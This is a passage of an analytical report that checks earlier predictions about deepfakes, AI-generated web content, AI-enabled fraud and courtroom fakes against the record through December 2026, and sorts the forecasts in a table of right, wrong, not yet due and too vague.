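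No reliable count of political denials seems to exist. Schiff and colleagues name a dozen countries, from Russia to Somalia, where politicians have adopted Trump's "fake news" complaint. Their list shows how widely the tactic has spread but not how often politicians use it, and most such complaints concern news reports, not recordings.

### Separating AI from the habit of denying

People caught on tape have always had reasons to deny it, and courts were dealing with double-exposed photographs in the 1860s. A politician who blames AI today might have blamed Photoshop or a clever editor in 2010. Substitution here would mean that people changed their excuse, but the number of denials and the number of people who believed them stayed the same.

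Detecting that switch would require counting every claim that a recording was doctored, not only claims of AI fakery, starting well before 2022, and dividing the total by the number of damaging recordings made public. Courts could similarly compare the number of challenges to recordings with the number of recordings offered. If AI had made a difference, the challenge rate should have risen more for voice recordings and video than for typed documents.

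More denials still wouldn't show that denying had become more effective. The best test of that would be a new version of the third study that used video and had the politician stay silent, issue a flat denial, or claim that AI made the recording. If the AI claim won more support than the flat denial, the difference would be the part of the dividend that comes from blaming AI.

Even that comparison could miss an effect of deepfakes, because they may have made flat denials more believable too. A viewer who knows about voice cloning can suspect a fake without the politician suggesting it. Repeating the original experiments with the same four scandals would show whether flat denials now work better than they did in October 2021. If they worked better against video but not against text, cheaper video fakes would be a better explanation than a general loss of trust in the press.

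## Earlier predictions compared with the record

People began forecasting the damage from deepfakes in 2018, when making a good one still took skill, and several of their deadlines have now passed. Most forecasters left out a deadline, a description of what would count as the forecast coming true, or both, so some of the best-known warnings can't be judged right or wrong.

### The 2018 bet

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard-MIT initiative on AI ethics, that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. The video had to get more than two million views before anyone debunked it (Political Wire, 2018, quoting WIRED). Hwang later wrote *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020) for a NATO centre.

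No video known to fit those terms appeared in 2018, so Crootof lost. Her forecast is the only one here worded precisely enough to settle without an argument about its meaning.

The same bet would have been hard to win for years afterwards. The two best-known election deepfakes, the 2023 Slovak recording and the 2024 New Hampshire robocall, were both audio, and the robocall went to at most 25,000 phones.

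### Chesney and Citron's warnings

Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019) grew out of a February 2018 blog post that started the legal debate. They wrote that realistic fakes would bring, "sooner rather than later, a disturbing array of malicious uses". One example was an imaginary recording of President Trump promising to do nothing if Russia interfered with certain NATO allies.

This prediction has come true if it means that several kinds of harmful deepfake are in use. People have used them in sexual abuse, scams, a robocall and a housing lawsuit. In March 2022 hackers also put a video on a Ukrainian news site that showed President Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender, though Europol, the EU's police agency, could not confirm at the time that it was a deepfake. But Chesney and Citron gave no quantity, so any number of malicious deepfakes from a hundred to a hundred million would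 fit their sentence.

Chesney and Citron predicted a "liar's dividend", in which people would escape blame by dismissing real recordings as fake. This has come true to the extent that litigants and politicians do dismiss recordings as AI-made, but judges have mostly rejected the claim.

### Where the 90% figure came from

The most repeated prediction in this debate is that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. People usually attribute it to Europol, but Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) cites a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a consultant on technology and politics, for the estimate. It also words the prediction more cautiously, saying experts estimated that "as much as 90 %" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026".

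In a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Schick said some experts she had spoken to thought that by the end of the decade "up to 90% of audiovisual content online will be synthetically generated". She called this a "punchy stat", but thought the direction was clear. This version of the forecast covers only video, pictures and sound, and it isn't due until about 2030.

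Schick didn't name the experts. Victor Riparbelli, who runs Synthesia, a company that sells AI-made video, was making similar forecasts at the time. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting in about 2020 that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick praised Synthesia in the same answer in which she gave the 90% figure, and she advises the company, according to *Nina Schick*, a profile on the site of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Riparbelli may have been one of her experts, but that is only a guess. Either way, a reader of the Europol report could not tell whether the number came from a researcher or from someone with a product to sell.

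The 90% estimate lost its hedges as people repeated it. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that Europol had estimated that 90% of online content "would be generated by AI by 2026". Others raised the figure, and Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) cited unnamed estimates that AI content "could soon account for 99% or more" of all information on the internet. That prediction can't be proved wrong, because it says only that this "could" happen and gives no date.

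Europol's deadline is at most a few weeks away, and the best measurements, which cover only text, are far below 90%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. It analysed more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for its detectors' errors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found clear signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July.

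Both teams used the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so language can't explain the gap. The gap probably comes from the corrections and from which pages each team counted. Both figures are far below 90%.

AI's share is higher among new pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, found that about half of new English-language articles were written mostly by AI, a share that has been flat since early 2025. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. If AI accounts for about a third of these newer pages but only a tenth of all pages, the newer pages make up roughly 30% of the total. Even if AI had written all of them, its overall share would have been about 30%, so the predicted 90% by 2026 was out of reach for text.

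The share may reach 90% later. Visokay and colleagues found that it has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate it would reach 90% in about 2034, although the rate has nearly doubled once already.

Schick was talking about pictures and video, and no one seems to have measured the AI share of those across the whole internet. The nearest figures are the roughly 6% of images that detectors flagged in Canadian election posts and in American campaign material. The share also depends on the definition of AI media. If Europol's phrase "generated or manipulated" includes every photo that a phone's software has sharpened, the share could already be very high.

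Even if the forecast had been right, the growth of synthetic content would reveal little about fabricated evidence. Europol itself noted that people make most synthetic media for gaming or to improve services. Using a chatbot to write a company's home page isn't fabricating evidence either, and about four fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the least-linked sites on the web, a group that includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor.

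### The World Economic Forum's ranking

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" (quoted in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute). The Forum defines short term as two years, so that period ended in January 2026.

It isn't clear what could have shown the Forum's ranking to be wrong, because it compares how severe experts think different risks could be, and a risk can be severe without happening. Many people would say that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza did far more damage in those two years than false posts did. The Forum could reply that misinformation helped to keep those wars going, and nobody could settle the argument. The Forum also warned that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". AI has certainly added some false material, but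 the rest of the warning can't be checked against the record, because something that "could" happen may never happen.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

Deloitte, the consulting firm, predicted in 2024 that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion" a year in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Biometric Update's headline described the $40 billion as losses from fraud powered by generative AI, but Deloitte's figure was for fraud losses overall.

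Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks for how much generative AI might help criminals, and assumed growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The $12.3 billion is therefore presumably what people lost to those frauds by any method, especially as criminals can hardly have stolen that much with generative AI in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If so, the $40 billion is also a total for all methods, and AI accounts for an unknown share of the increase.

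At the 32% annual growth rate Deloitte gives, losses would rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to about $21 billion in 2025, $28 billion in 2026 and $37 billion in 2027, so its $40 billion forecast looks rounded up. The FBI published its 2023 report in April 2024, so its figure for 2027 should arrive around April 2028. Even a total of $40 billion wouldn't prove Deloitte right about AI, since that would also require an estimate of what criminals would have stolen without it.

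A later Deloitte forecast covers only scams in which the victim is tricked into sending money. It projects that losses will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion by 2028, about 16% a year. The two forecasts use different data, so they don't contradict each other, but the later one is much more plausible.

Most of this fraud also involves no fabricated evidence. Deloitte's opening example is an employee in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all deepfakes. That is impersonation, and very little of the fraud the FBI counts involves anything like a forged receipt or a fake photo of a dented car.

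### Forecasts about the courts

In *“Deepfakes” in the Courtroom*, Pfefferkorn (2020) wrote that deepfakes would "inevitably" start coming up in court. She expected some expense, but predicted that courts would "be able to handle the challenges posed by deepfakes" much as they had handled earlier forgeries. She therefore opposed a stricter test for video evidence.

This prediction is right only if judges working with the existing rules catch or exclude most fakes without throwing out much genuine evidence. In the known cases, they have mostly done so. Judge Kolakowski caught the *Mendones* videos, and federal judges report very few challenges. Pfefferkorn told Starling Lab's students that she still didn't know of any lawyer who had knowingly tried to submit a deepfake. She was also right about the cost, since the casino in *DeMissie* needed a forensic analyst to answer a baseless claim.

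Some cases count against her prediction. False evidence in *Hernandez* got an innocent person indicted, though nobody has shown that AI made it. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court excluded videos that may have been genuine. The first was a failure of the kind she thought courts could avoid, and the second may have been. Her prediction seems right so far for federal courts, but nobody has surveyed the state and family courts where judges expect the most trouble.

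Pfefferkorn's confidence didn't depend on detection software. She quoted two Stanford colleagues, Dan Boneh and Andrew Grotto, who thought detecting deepfakes would "in the long-run" probably be "a losing battle or at best a stalemate". OpenAI gave the judiciary much the same warning in October 2026.

Maura Grossman, who works on law and computer science at two Canadian universities, predicted that courts would face false claims that evidence was a deepfake before they faced actual deepfakes. She also co-wrote *Deepfakes in Court* (Dalal, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which advises judges on how to manage allegedly AI-made material. She was right in the American cases described earlier. Defendants and companies were suggesting in 2022 and 2023 that evidence might be a deepfake, and the *Mendones* ruling came in 2025. This comparison includes only the fakes that courts noticed, and they may have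 missed earlier ones.

### Forecasters who expected no flood

In early 2023 LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant only for researchers, was leaked, and many experts expected a wave of disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, arguing that disinformation already cost very little to produce and that cost was not what limited it. Later that year Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in *Misinformation reloaded?* that existing research suggested generative AI would have "at best modest effects" on misinformation.

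Neither group said how large an effect would prove them wrong. A doubling of the total number of falsehoods seems a fair test, since a "flood" should mean at least that. AI's share of European fact-checks has been between 12% and 20% since October 2025. If the number of conventional falsehoods held steady, the total grew by a quarter at most, so the calm forecasters pass this test. The 2024 elections also matched their predictions. Both groups assessed their own predictions, Kapoor and Narayanan in the essay on 78 election deepfakes and Simon and Altay in *Don't Panic Yet*, so their verdicts deserve some suspicion. But the News Literacy Project's count of American falsehoods, which neither group made, also supports them.

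AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* claimed that generative AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities". That was a reasonable description of text in 2023, but it is harder to defend for video. Lyu (2026) writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that fake faces, voices and bodies improved that year far more than many experts had expected.

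Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that the biggest danger from language models was probably personal conversation, which can persuade people much better than one message sent to everyone. Catalogues of viral clips would miss these conversations, because a scammer's chatbot that talks to one widow for three weeks leaves nothing for a fact-checker to find. The evidence that supports the rest of their forecast therefore doesn't test this warning.

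Among the predictions that generative AI would do little harm, the largest error concerned honest mistakes. Simon and colleagues listed four worries about the technology and set aside the last, that people would accidentally spread false information a chatbot had made up. They did "not see a clear route" by which such mistakes would do serious harm to society. Invented citations have since spread in this way, and more than 2,300 court decisions now deal with errors of this kind. Simon and colleagues were writing about public debate, where they may still be right, but the clearest AI-driven rise in false material in this record was in the category they set aside.

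Kapoor and Narayanan were more accurate on this point. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, argued that malicious use was getting too much attention and that questionable but well-meant uses by companies and ordinary people mattered at least as much.

### The forecasts sorted

| Forecast | Deadline | What would count as coming true | December 2026 |
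|---|---|---|---|
| Crootof's bet | End of 2018 | A deepfake video disrupts a campaign, with over two million views before anyone debunks it | Wrong |
| Riparbelli, 95% of internet content | 2025 | AI generates 95% of content on some reasonable count | Wrong |
| Europol, up to 90% of online content | 2026 | The same, at or near 90% | Wrong |
| Schick, up to 90% of audiovisual content | End of the decade | The same, for pictures, sound and video | Not yet due |
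| Deloitte, $40 billion | 2027 | Losses near $40 billion, with AI behind most of the rise | Not yet due |
| World Economic Forum, top short-term risk | January 2026 | Unclear | Too vague |
| Axios, 99% or more "soon" | None | Unclear | Too vague |
| Chesney and Citron, malicious uses | "Sooner rather than later" | Several harmful kinds in real use | Right, with no quantity to test |
| Pfefferkorn, courts will cope | None | Courts stop most fakes under existing rules | Right so far in federal courts |
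| Grossman, false claims first | None | Courts meet false claims before actual deepfakes | Right, for fakes that courts noticed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, no tidal wave | None | Political falsehoods rise far less than twofold | Right so far |
| Simon and colleagues, modest effects | None | The same, for misinformation generally | Right so far, except on honest mistakes |

The calm forecasters did better, but their predictions were harder to prove wrong. Of the five forecasts marked right, four had no deadline and the fifth said only "sooner rather than later". A forecast that something won't happen also counts as right until it happens. The forecasts that failed outright were the ones that gave a number and a year.

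### How the forecasters went wrong

The alarmed forecasters predicted the technology better than they predicted how people would use it. Schick said in 2021 that by the end of the decade a YouTuber would be able to make what at the time only a Hollywood studio could, and that already looks close. The forecasters' mistake was to assume that everyone who could make such material would do so.

Kapoor and Narayanan list several earlier examples of the same reasoning. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because it might produce misinformation, and the press raised similar fears about LLaMA in 2023 and about photo editing on phones in 2024. A 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate.

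Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, published soon after ChatGPT's release, used the same reasoning. It called the new models "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". Its first example was the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where users had posted wrong answers copied from a chatbot. These were careless errors, like the invented citations, so the example matched the later record more closely than the prediction it was meant to support.

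Leaving out conventional fakes causes a different problem. A forecast of how much content AI will make, or of when the first deepfake scandal will come, can be right even if the total amount of deception stays the same. Schick recognized this in 2021, when she said political deepfakes hadn't done much damage yet because older kinds of disinformation already worked so well that nobody needed them. Unworried forecasters can make the reverse mistake by treating the supply of old fakes as proof that AI adds nothing. That argument holds for miscaptioned war photos, but much less well for doctored photos in insurance claims.

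Many people on both sides have judged too early. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) found 556 posts with AI-made pictures or videos that users had flagged through Community Notes, with over 1.5 billion views in total. Their share of all notes peaked in March 2023, after a new version of the image generator Midjourney came out, and then settled at around 0.2%. A reader in mid-2024 could have concluded that AI pictures had been a fad, but by January 2026 AI was involved in 20% of European fact-checks. The two percentages have different denominators, but the increase is clear. The share of fact-checks was back to 15% by September, so it was also wrong to assume that the climb would continue.

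Assessments of the quality of fakes go out of date even faster than counts of them. Pfefferkorn's article quotes a 2019 New York Times report that deepfake technology was improving at a rate that surprised AI experts, and Lyu says much the same about 2025. If experts have been underestimating the rate of improvement for six years, an assessment of last year's fakes is a poor guide to next year's.

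Treating few detected fakes as evidence of few fakes is the error that most favors those who predicted little harm. Crootof could have won her cocktail bet only if somebody exposed a fake. Pfefferkorn knows of no lawyer who has knowingly offered a deepfake, but she would not know of one who did so undetected. The error matters more for small insurance claims than for federal trials, where an opponent can object. None of the forecasts above estimates the number of fakes in small insurance claims.

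A forecaster could still make a bet on terms as clear as Crootof's. For example, they could bet that if Swedish insurers repeat their 2022 review on the claims they reject in 2027, the insurers will find manipulated attachments in at least 15% of them, up from 5% in the 2022 review.
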